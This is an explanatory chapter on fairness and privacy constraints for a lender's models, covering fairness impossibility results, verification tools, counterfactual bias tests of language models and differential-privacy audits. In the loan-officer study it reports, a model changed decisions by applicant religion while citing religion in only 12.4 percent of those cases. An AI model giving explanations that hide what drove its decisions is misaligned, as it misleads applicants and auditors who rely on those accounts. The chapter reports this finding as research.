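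If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, however the model is adjusted. In the table, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for both groups. Group A has a base rate of 50 percent, so its false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent. Group B has a base rate of 25 percent, so its false positive rate is 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 6.7 percent.

Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a study of the COMPAS dispute. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for scores that are calibrated in each group. Calibration means, for example, that 70 percent of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 repay. With such scores, the two groups can have the same average score among repayers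 and the same average score among defaulters only if their base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds when groups repay at different rates. Suppose 50 percent of applicants in group A and 25 percent in group B would repay. If the lender approves 80 percent of repayers and 20 percent of defaulters in each group, it approves 50 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B. The lender can only satisfy both constraints by approving repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which would make the model useless.

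*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports results for neural networks trained to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, with and without a demographic parity constraint. On one dataset, the constraint reduced the gap in positive prediction rates between men and women from 17.2 percentage points to 0.4, but increased the equal-opportunity gap from 7.5 points to 32.3. On newer data from California, the demographic parity gap fell from 9.2 points to 2.9, while the equal-opportunity gap rose from 2.0 to 6.1. Under a 5-point limit on each gap, the unconstrained California model failed only the demographic parity test, and the constrained model failed only the equal-opportunity test.

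These results concern exact equality, which constraints rarely require. If the base rates were 50 and 45 percent instead of 50 and 25, the false positive rates would be 20 and 16.4 percent, which is within a 5-point tolerance. But tolerances help less when base rates are far apart. Suppose PPV and FNR may each differ by 5 points between the groups in the table, in whichever direction most reduces the gap in false positive rates, while their averages stay the same. The false positive rates would still be about 8.5 points apart.

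The lender can also choose a measure by the harm at stake. If wrongful refusal does the most damage, because it keeps people from buying homes or starting businesses, equal opportunity is the natural choice. If lending people money they can't repay is the greater danger, the lender should compare false positive rates or its borrowers' default rates. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because a creditworthy applicant who was refused and a borrower who went bankrupt may reasonably disagree about which error matters more.

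A third reply is to change the decision process. The formula treats the base rate as fixed, but whether people repay depends partly on the loan. If smaller instalments raised group B's repayment rate from 25 to 40 percent, its false positive rate would be 13.3 percent at the same PPV and FNR, and the gap would halve. If better information raised PPV to 0.95 in both groups, the original false positive rates would fall to 4.2 and 1.4 percent. This reply can help applicants the most of the three, since it reduces errors or defaults instead of redistributing them. It also costs more, and the engineer who maintains the scoring model usually has no authority over loan terms.

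### Proving that a model satisfies a fairness constraint

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes auditing, which searches for a case that violates a fairness criterion, from verification, which aims to prove that no such case exists within a stated domain. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) notes that a search that finds no discrimination does not guarantee that the model is fair.

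To prove individual fairness, Khedr and Shoukry combine two copies of a neural network into one larger network. The first copy receives applicant x, the second receives x′, and the combined output is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they agree. The verifier then checks whether any permitted pair of applicants can produce a 1. It first replaces each neuron, a small unit of calculation, with a simpler approximation that allows every output the real neuron could produce and some that it could not. If this looser network never outputs 1, the real one cannot either. Otherwise, the verifier tightens the approximation until it finds a proof or a real pair of applicants whom the model treats differently.

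This search can take impractically long, so published examples are small. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested two income classifiers, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and the other with a single hidden layer of 50. They tried to certify that the decision for each person in a sample would stay the same when the person's features changed. When only the protected trait could change, they certified 89 percent of people for the first network and 87 percent for the second, in less than a second each. When the other features could also move by up to 0.10, the certified shares fell to 22 and 27 percent, and the average time for the second network rose to 99 seconds. Part of this fall was unavoidable, because anyone close enough to the cut-off must fail such a test. The NNV3 tool does not yet support attention, a component of most large language models, so it could not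 verify the lender's assistant.

Group fairness requires one more ingredient. An approval rate depends on who applies, so the verifier needs a population model, which specifies how probable each kind of applicant is. Boetius and colleagues then calculate bounds on each group's approval rate:

1. Divide the space of possible applicants into boxes, such as ages 30 to 40 with incomes of $40,000 to $50,000.
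2. Calculate limits on the network's output over each whole box.
3. If the network approves everyone in a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound on the approval rate. If it refuses everyone, subtract the probability from the upper bound, which starts at 100 percent.
4. Split the remaining boxes and repeat until the bounds settle the question.

Suppose the bounds are 57 to 59 percent for men and 52 to 55 percent for women. The gap could be anywhere from 2 to 7 points, so these bounds don't settle whether the model meets a 5-point limit. If further splitting narrows the bounds to 57.5 to 58 percent and 53.5 to 54 percent, the gap is at most 4.5 points, and the verifier has proved that the model complies. Unlike a confidence interval, this proof has no error rate, although it applies only to the population model.

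The number of inputs is the main obstacle to verification. On census data, Boetius and colleagues verified a ten-neuron network with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes. With eight inputs, which allow 2.4 billion combinations, the method exceeded its one-hour limit. Network size mattered much less. With four inputs, even 10,000 neurons barely affected the running time, perhaps because the larger networks had not learned a more complicated rule. Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain the difficulty for their geometric method in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*. Dividing each of 11 continuous inputs into ten intervals produces 100 billion regions, and a real credit application can easily have more than 11 inputs.

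Newer methods choose more selectively where to split the input space. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to estimate where a network's output changes from acceptable to unacceptable, and concentrates the splitting there. Its experiments cover control networks, not fairness constraints. For aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 300 neurons, the upper and lower bounds on the probability of safe behaviour were 1.5 to 7.6 points apart after at most six and a half minutes. For rocket-landing networks with nine inputs, they were 8 to 65 points apart. Bounds that wide would rarely show whether a network meets a 5-point fairness limit. In the worst case, the computation required still grows steeply with the number of inputs. *BaB-prob* (2025) also provides guaranteed verdicts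 about probabilities, but its experiments concern random noise added to single inputs.

### Sampling with a guaranteed error rate

Bastani and colleagues avoid dividing the space. Their tool, VeriFair, draws simulated applicants from the population model, runs the classifier on them and estimates each group's approval rate. A concentration inequality then limits how far the estimates are likely to be from the true rates. A standard example is Hoeffding's inequality for n independent draws:

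P(|estimate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

This formula requires about 74,000 draws to estimate an approval rate to within half a percentage point with an error probability of 5 percent. Reducing the error probability to one in 10 billion requires about 474,000, only 6.4 times as many. Improving precision increases the number of draws much faster, since halving ε always quadruples it. VeriFair uses a version of the inequality that remains valid no matter how often the tool checks its results, so it can stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

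VeriFair only needs to run the model being tested, so it works on much larger networks than the exact methods do. Bastani and colleagues applied it to a network with 16 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that recognised drawings of dogs. They tested whether the network recognised drawings from outside the United States nearly as often as American ones, a form of equal opportunity. VeriFair needed 14,000 simulated drawings per group and about five minutes for an error probability of one in 100,000, and 28,000 drawings per group and about ten minutes for one in 10 billion. The network failed the test because it recognised foreign drawings only about 59 percent as often as American ones.

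VeriFair can be slow when a model's shortfall is close to the permitted limit. When the researchers set the limit at 41 percent, almost exactly the model's true shortfall, the tool had not reached a verdict after 96 hours. It can also be slow for rare groups, because it discards simulated people until it finds a member of the group. For a group that makes up one in 1,000 of the population, it would discard an average of 999 draws for each one it used.

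VeriFair's tiny error probability covers only sampling error. If the simulated applicants differ from the lender's real ones, its verdict can be wrong for the lender even when it is almost certainly correct for the simulation. When no population model is available, Bastani and colleagues suggest running the tool on real people as they arrive. This removes the modelling error, but an unfair model may then make many decisions before the tool detects the problem.

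*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses samples to build a simplified model of a neural network as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. The model's probabilities are close to the network's, with a chosen level of confidence. The states can include hidden neurons, so engineers can investigate which neurons contribute most to a gap between groups and adjust them. One network in the paper's tests, trained on German credit data, badly failed its fairness constraint.

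Outside auditors often have only a limited number of real records to submit. Pitsiorlas and colleagues simulated such audits with a 5-point limit on the gap between groups and a maximum of 4,000 queries, stopping each audit when the evidence seemed sufficient. When the gap in positive predictions was about 17 points, the audits needed around 200 queries on average. When it was about 9 points, they needed about 2,400, and more than a quarter were still inconclusive. Equal opportunity was harder to test because only people who actually had high incomes counted. The audits were inconclusive 80 percent of the time for a gap of 7.5 points and 70 percent of the time for a gap of 8.2 points. The stopping rules were approximate, so these audits did not have VeriFair's guaranteed error rate.

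In one case, access to a model's raw scores reduced the number of queries from 2,349 to 708. But the auditor was then comparing the groups' average scores instead of the decisions, and a model can give groups the same average score and still approve them at different rates.

### Small groups, biased labels and levelling down

A model can have equal approval rates for men and women, and for younger and older people, yet very different rates for combinations of sex and age. Suppose the lender approves 70 percent of younger men and 70 percent of older women, but only 50 percent of older men and 50 percent of younger women. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 60 percent for men, women, younger people and older people. The gaps by sex and by age are both zero, even though the rates for some of the four groups differ by 20 points.

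Testing every combination of traits divides people into very small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status produce 80 combinations. With 10,000 applicants, the average group has 125 members, and an approval rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of almost 9 points. Even if the model treated all 80 groups alike, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 20 points. Equal opportunity leaves even fewer people to compare because it considers only qualified applicants. For the smallest groups, individual fairness is often easier to test, because an engineer can change the trait on any application and doesn't need many real members of the group.

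The table of loan outcomes also assumed that the lender knew who would repay. A real lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approves. It can therefore calculate demographic parity and predictive parity from its own records, but not equal opportunity or equalised odds. To estimate those, it might approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses.

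The labels a lender does have may be biased, as they were when Optum used past spending to represent medical need. Suppose 150 people in group B would repay, but the lender's records list them as defaulters because staff counted a single late payment as a default. The records show 250 repayers in the group, of whom the lender approves 200, or 80 percent. If the lender approves the 150 misclassified people at the same low rate as other recorded defaulters, it approves only 10 of them. Its true approval rate for group B's repayers is then 210 out of 400, or 52.5 percent. If group A's labels are correct, its repayers are approved at 80 percent, so a model that satisfies equal opportunity in the records has a true gap of 27.5 percentage points.

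*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) offers a partial check by changing selected training labels that may be biased and testing whether a particular person's prediction would have been different. This can identify decisions that depend on doubtful labels, but it can't determine which labels are correct. Demographic parity has an advantage here because measuring it requires no repayment labels.

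Finally, a lender can close a gap by making one group worse off. It could achieve demographic parity in the table by refusing half of the people it now approves in group A. Both approval rates would then be 25 percent, but 200 people who would have repaid would lose their loans, and nobody in group B would gain anything. The lender could satisfy equalised odds by approving another 100 people in group B who would default, which would leave the supposedly disadvantaged group with more debt they couldn't repay.

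To prevent this, the lender can add limits that apply to each group separately, such as approving at least 80 percent of people who would repay and at most 20 percent of people who would default. The lender in the table already satisfies both limits, although it violates demographic parity and equalised odds. Under these limits alone, the lender could still approve every repayer in group A and only 80 percent in group B, so it also needs a limit on the gap between groups.

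## Testing whether language models react to protected traits

The group measures for loan decisions need a decision for each person, the person's group and, in most cases, the outcome. When a customer asks the lender's assistant how to combine three debts, the assistant replies with a page of advice, which contains no approval to count and can't be checked against later repayment. The lender also may not know the customer's sex or ethnicity. The survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that group measures require class labels and a count of each group's members under each label, which generated text does not supply.

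Hiding a protected trait from the model works poorly with text. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models can infer an author's age, location and gender from ordinary writing. Deleting a trait can also ruin the meaning. For example, a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal makes no sense without Portugal. The paper adds that different populations and uses call for different fairness requirements, so it recommends evaluating each use separately.

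Engineers often use counterfactual tests, in which they change the name or gender in a prompt and compare the model's answers. These tests apply individual fairness to two imaginary customers who differ only in the protected trait.

### Flips and their direction

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers and prepared two versions of each of 2,500 synthetic applications. When the versions differed in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair with identical finances, the model wrote that the applicant's debts were a decisive problem in one version but were outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed, so someone reading its explanations would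 have missed most of the effect.

The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both versions received the same decision. It compares the number of applications approved only in the first version with the number approved only in the second. If the trait has no effect, random changes should be equally likely in either direction.

The direction of the changes can matter more than their number. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) asked five models to rate the urgency of 9,346 emergency cases, then changed the patient's gender and first name. Nemotron-3-Super changed 43.8 percent of its ratings, but it rated the woman as less urgent about as often as the man (a ratio of 0.92). DeepSeek-V3.1 changed only 12.0 percent, but it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. In chest pain cases, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 91 times and the man 10 times,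 a difference of about eight standard errors. It would still have passed a constraint that allows a 5-point gap between groups, because the shares of women and men it rated as high-urgency differed by only 2.4 points.

Much of a flip rate, the share of pairs with different answers, can be noise. Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from each case, which should have made the two versions identical. DeepSeek still gave different ratings in 11.9 percent of pairs, even with random sampling turned off, so most of its original 12.0 percent was probably noise. The differences did stop favoring one direction, with the ratio falling to 1.00.

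### The paraphrase baseline

A model's answers can vary even between identical prompts, and editing a prompt adds another possible explanation for a changed answer. Every edit changes the prompt's wording as well as its meaning, and the model may react to the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions where it should not have affected the diagnosis. A model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9 percent of its answers after the swap. It changed 14.1 percent when they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence, and the difference was not statistically significant. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after a paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

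Their procedure has six steps:

1. Swap the gendered words in each prompt and measure the share of tokens that changed.
2. Have another language model paraphrase the original prompt, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of tokens. Larger edits cause more flips: on one question, paraphrases that changed 5 percent of the tokens flipped 6 percent of answers, while those that changed 60 percent flipped 14 percent.
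3. Run the tested model on the original, the gender swap and the paraphrase, and record the probability it gives to each possible answer.
4. For each prompt, calculate how far the gender swap moved these probabilities and how far the paraphrase moved them.
5. Subtract the paraphrase's effect from the gender swap's effect for each prompt, and test whether the average difference is above zero. This paired test allows for the fact that some prompts are close calls that almost any edit would disturb.
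6. If there is reason to expect a particular direction, code each swap as +1 (to female) or −1 (to male) and use regression to estimate how far it shifts the answer that way.

Step 4 can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the answer probabilities before and after an edit, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)], summed over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if P and Q have no answer in common.

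Suppose a model's probability of answering "approve" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 when the application is changed to describe a woman. "Approve" is still the most probable answer, so the flip rate does not count the change. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.02. If the lender's software samples answers from these probabilities, the refusal rate would triple from 5 to 15 percent.

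Yang and colleagues used the procedure to reanalyse MedPerturb, an earlier study of 100 patient cases. That study had concluded that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. The reanalysis involved 120 tests, one for each combination of two models, three yes-or-no questions about care, four kinds of edit and five measures of change. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved adding colourful language to the smaller model's prompts, and they covered only two of the questions. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a detectable effect.

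Repeating the unchanged prompt would have been too weak a baseline. The edit changed answers more than repetition did in 14 of the 24 combinations of model, question and edit, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them significantly more than paraphrasing did. The procedure can detect large effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender flipped 87 percent of the smaller model's answers.

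A non-significant result does not show that a model passes, because the tests could easily miss a modest effect with 100 cases, and a paraphrase that subtly changes the meaning makes the baseline harder to exceed. A constraint also needs a limit on how far the effect can exceed that of paraphrasing. For the 919 medical questions, the smaller model's excess was 0.8 points, and the reported p-value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −2 to 3 points. The model would pass under a 5-point limit, but the result would be inconclusive under a 2-point limit. The larger model's excess was significant at 1.4 points, with an interval of roughly 0 to 3, but its results under the two limits would be the same.

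### Small shifts in one direction

Yang and colleagues found gender bias when they asked models whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. They used 4,472 biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. For the model Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. In the regression, changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor", ln[p/(1 − p)], by about 0.5. For a biography with even odds, that would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 percent. Most biographies were far from even odds, so few answers flipped. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, a smaller model's excess flips were not significant, but the shift was still clear in the regression.

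A lender has good reason to look for such shifts because they determine the outcome for applicants near the cut-off. A model could show almost no flips on a test set with few borderline cases, then treat men and women differently when a recession brings in more borderline applicants.

For the same reason, one of the paper's null results does not rule out a consistent effect of protected traits. On DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decision scenarios, describing a person as Black instead of white raised a Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. None of the 14 comparisons by race, gender or age significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but these tests measured only the size of the changes in the answers, not their direction. If paraphrases raise some applicants' log-odds by one unit and lower others' by the same amount, the effects largely cancel across a population. A trait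 that raises everyone's log-odds by one unit would produce similar divergences without this cancellation.

Young and Matthews found a pattern like this in DeepSeek. Replacing a patient's first name with another from the same gender and racial group changed 9.9 percent of ratings, and changing only the gender changed 11.0 percent. These flip rates are close, but the ratio of changes against women to changes against men was 1.02 for the name swap and 1.57 for the gender swap. A lender should therefore test whether changes favor one group, even when the flip rate is no higher than the baseline.

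Divergence tests also need the model's answer probabilities, which some providers do not disclose. When the model writes a page of free-text advice, a tester can learn little about it from the probability of the next token. The tester would have to sample many complete replies and have people or another model score them.

### Test prompts and real conversations

Many counterfactual tests use templates, which are sentences with a blank for the group, such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, found that many models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences were about white people than when they were about other groups. They suspect that unusual wording, rather than real hostility, causes these errors.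 English texts seldom mention that someone is white, so "a White cartoonist" is a rare phrase, and models may make more mistakes on unusual text. Further experiments are needed to confirm this. If it is right, a paraphrase baseline would not solve the problem, because an ordinary paraphrase would not be equally unusual.

The text around a test item can change a model's score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines reward models, which rate a language model's responses during training. On one ethics test, five reward models scored between 0.42 and 0.59 with the original template, and between 0.69 and 0.79 with an instruction that matched the task.

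Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether short, artificial tests predict behaviour in more realistic tasks. They measured stereotypes about gender and occupation in seven models, using three short tests and three longer tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product, and preparing exercises for English learners. The model that was least biased on the short tests was no more likely than one picked at random to be the least biased on the longer tasks. Results on the longer tasks also correlated little with one another. A lender would therefore learn little about bias in a model's debt advice by testing it on bedtime stories, even though writing them is a realistic task.

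*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) uses a more natural design that adds questions seeking high-stakes advice to the end of real conversations. One of its sources contains 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. The lender could do the same with past chats, if its privacy rules allow it. This design gives less control, because people from different groups may also discuss different subjects, and either the group or the subject could affect the advice.

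### When a trait should change the answer

Some answers should depend on a protected trait. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases from their comparisons because the cases involved conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease. A customer who asks the lender's assistant about grants for women who start businesses also needs an answer that takes gender into account.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) made this distinction explicit in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male), and gave each pair one of three labels.

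| Label | Required behaviour | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Use the trait where it is relevant | Notable female or male film-makers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

A language model assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. To label a pair "dependent", the model had to cite the specific content that should differ. Even among the 1,144 pairs from a health dataset, only 87 received this label. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels express contestable ethical judgements. A lender that adopted such a scheme would have to defend its own labels, since moving a prompt from "invariant" to "dependent" removes it from the test.

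### Training for invariance

Ordinary training can make a model more sensitive to protected traits. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Demir and colleagues gave their reward model identical replies under both versions of each invariant prompt. The white version received the higher score in 69 percent of comparisons, and the male version in 74 percent. The reward model also scored replies higher when they were written for the group named in the prompt, which trains the language model to tailor its answers to that group. A constant bonus for one group, by contrast, would do no harm, because their training method compares only replies to the same prompt.

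Their most successful remedy, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, compares replies to two versions of a prompt, such as one from a woman and one from a man:

1. The model writes 16 replies to each version.
2. Fixed rules change the gendered words in the man's replies so that they refer to a woman.
3. The reward model scores both sets under the woman's prompt, and the difference between their average scores is the first gap. Using one prompt for both sets cancels any constant bonus for that prompt.
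4. The same comparison under the man's prompt gives the second gap.
5. Training rewards good replies as usual but also penalises ½(first gap)² + ½(second gap)².

The researchers tested this on a model with 4 billion parameters, first trained on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model's replies more helpful, but it also produced the largest difference between groups on DiscrimEval and the lowest scores for equal treatment in open-ended replies. The new method scored highest for equal treatment, with similar general quality, but it slowed the growth of bias rather than preventing it.

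A simpler method, which penalised differences in next-token probabilities, did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on free text. When a white user asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, a model trained this way generated an answer that described race as irrelevant. Its answer to a Black user recommended Black-led financial institutions and churches and included doubtful statistics about Black savers. A yes-or-no test of the lender's assistant could miss such differences.

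The researchers also trained models on a mixture of prompts, applying the penalty only to invariant pairs. This largely preserved the quality of open-ended replies that should depend on the trait. However, the models answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently, and their DiscrimEval gap ended at the same level as under ordinary training.

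The scores for open-ended replies are uncertain because the three language models that judged them showed only fair agreement beyond chance. Each judge saw one reply and had to imagine the other version of the prompt, so it could not compare the two replies. The training penalty can also miss differences in advice, because it compares only average reward. It could be zero even if the assistant recommended a savings account to men and an equally well-scored debt plan to women.

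## Privacy constraints: proofs about training and audits that can refute them

A counterfactual test for privacy would have to change the training data instead of the prompt, by training one model with a customer's data and another without it, then comparing the two. Suppose the lender wants to fine-tune its assistant (train an existing model further) on old conversations in which customers gave account numbers and explained missed payments. It wants to promise each customer that including her conversations will hardly change what the finished model might reveal. Differential privacy defines that promise mathematically. Engineers can prove that a training procedure satisfies the definition, and auditors can sometimes disprove a claim that it does.

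### The definition

Let M be a training procedure that involves chance, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

S could be all the models that would complete "Her account number is" with a particular customer's number. Ignoring δ, adding that customer's data to the training data can multiply the probability of getting such a model by at most 1.1 if ε is 0.1, 2.7 if ε is 1, 148 if ε is 5 and about 3,000 if ε is 8.

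The δ permits rare exceptions, which can be severe. A procedure that publishes each customer's file with probability δ, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. With 100,000 customers and δ = 1/100,000, it would publish one file on average. The lender should therefore choose a δ far smaller than one divided by its number of customers.

The lender must also decide what counts as one person's data. Google's report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that the company trained privately from the start, with ε at most 2. That guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. If one person's data fill k protected units, the simplest bound multiplies ε by k. Under a guarantee of ε = 1 per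 conversation, a customer with ten conversations would have a weaker guarantee of ε = 10, and the permitted factor would rise from 2.7 to about 22,000. The lender would do better to treat all of a customer's data as one protected unit.

### Sensitivity, noise and the privacy budget

Private training builds on a method for publishing a single number privately. Suppose the lender publishes how many customers defaulted last month. Adding or removing one customer changes the count by at most 1, and this maximum change is the count's sensitivity. The lender can mask the change by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at a distance z from its centre is proportional to exp(−|z|/b). Moving the centre by 1 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b), so setting b = 1/ε satisfies the definition with δ = 0. For other quantities, b is the sensitivity divided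 by ε. The noise on the count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 customers at ε = 1, and 14 at ε = 0.1.

The sensitivity of total income has no natural limit, because one customer's income could be any size. The lender has to cap each income before adding them up, say at $200,000. At ε = 1, the noise on the total then has a standard deviation of about $283,000. Dividing by 10,000 customers to get the average reduces this to about $28.

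Privacy losses accumulate, a property called composition. If the lender publishes twelve monthly counts at ε = 0.1 each, the total ε is at most 1.2, and more careful accounting can often prove a smaller total for long series of releases. Engineers therefore treat ε as a budget. Further computation on a private result cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again, a property called post-processing. A private model therefore remains private however many questions people ask it.

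### Private training, step by step

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training repeatedly calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust each of the model's weights to reduce its error. DP-SGD limits each record's influence on the gradient and hides what remains:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
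2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient's length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to C. One record can then change the sum of the gradients by at most C, which is the sensitivity.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
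6. Repeat, while accounting software combines the privacy losses of all the steps into one ε for the chosen δ.

The noise stays the same size while the sum of the real gradients grows with the batch, so private training works best with huge batches. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch and σ ≈ 0.61.

The proof covers only data that went through this procedure. If the lender uses this procedure to fine-tune a model that another company trained without it, the proof covers the conversations of the lender's customers but not the original training data. It also doesn't cover a balance that the assistant looks up during a conversation.

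### How an attack becomes a bound

In a membership inference attack, someone studies a trained model and guesses whether a particular record was in its training data. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker guesses "in". The probability of a result in S is the attack's true positive rate (TPR) when the record was in the data, and its false positive rate (FPR) when it was not. Putting these into the definition gives

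TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ)/FPR]

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3. A procedure with ε = 1 would limit the true positive rate to about 2.7 percent at that false positive rate, so the attack refutes a claim of ε = 1.

That calculation treats the rates as known exactly. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) allows for sampling error by using a lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and an upper limit for the false positive rate. It makes the same calculation for guesses of "out" and keeps the larger bound. If the lender trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and observes true and false positive rates of exactly 10 and 1 percent, 95 percent intervals for the two rates reduce the bound from 2.3 to about 1.5, which still refutes ε =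 1. With 100 models of each kind, the bound falls to zero.

Even a perfect attack cannot prove a large ε from a few runs. If it makes no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind, the same method proves only that ε is at least about 5.6. Refuting a claim of ε = 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind, which is infeasible for a large language model.

A failed attack proves nothing about the procedure. If the attacker does no better than chance, the formula gives ε ≥ 0, which is true of every procedure, including one whose models reveal all the training data in reply to a prompt the attacker didn't try. By contrast, a run of conversations without a leak can support an upper limit on the leak rate in similar conversations. Differential privacy is a claim about every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible attack, and no sample of attacks represents them all.

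### Canaries and audits in one run

An auditor also needs some control over the training data. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that nobody can reliably estimate the success of membership inference just by querying one released model. The estimate requires comparing training with a given record to training without it, and the released model comes from only one of the two.

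Auditors create the comparison with canaries, which are artificial records planted in the training data. To avoid training thousands of models, they can plant many canaries in one. Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed in 2023 how to draw valid conclusions from a single run. The lender could invent 1,000 conversations, toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and train once. An auditor who doesn't know how the coins landed then guesses which conversations were included, usually by checking which ones the model assigns unusually high probability. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, each guess has at most an e/(1 + e) chance of being right, or about 73 percent. Getting 800 right would be strong evidence against the claim. Ordinary confidence intervals don't apply, because all the canaries influenced the same model and the guesses may not be independent.

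The choice of canaries affects how much leakage an audit can detect. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used a language model with increased sampling randomness to write canaries in the form of strange but mostly well-formed emails. The audited model memorised these more easily than canaries from earlier methods. They contain no private data, so engineers can read them freely and plant several copies. In single-run audits, including one canary can make the model less sensitive to a similar one, so both become harder to detect. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) address this by looking for canaries that strongly affect their own scores but barely affect each other's. On image classifiers and small networks, their method found more leakage than earlier ways of designing canaries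 for single runs, with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

### How close audits come to the proofs

A proof gives an upper bound on the true ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that audits of private training can come within about 30 percent of the proved ε under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. Researchers first achieved this for a very powerful attacker, who chooses a canary's gradient directly. The proofs therefore do not greatly overstate ε against such attackers.

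Lower bounds from single-run audits have moved closer to the proved ε. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple procedure that adds Gaussian noise to a list of secret bits. With enough bits, the audit's lower bound reached the proved ε. For full DP-SGD training, the bound was stronger than those from earlier single-run methods but still below the proved ε.

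Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, narrowed that gap for an auditor who can see every noisy update during training. Their method measures how far each update points in a canary's direction and adds up the results. The totals follow one bell curve for absent canaries and another, shifted to one side, for included canaries. The method estimates ε from the two curves, whereas earlier methods lost information by reducing each total to a yes-or-no guess. For an image classifier with a proved ε of 8, it gave a lower bound of 6.7, compared with 3.3 from Steinke's method and 4.7 from a 2025 method by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues. Across all privacy levels tested, the new bounds were 63 to 84 percent of the proved values.

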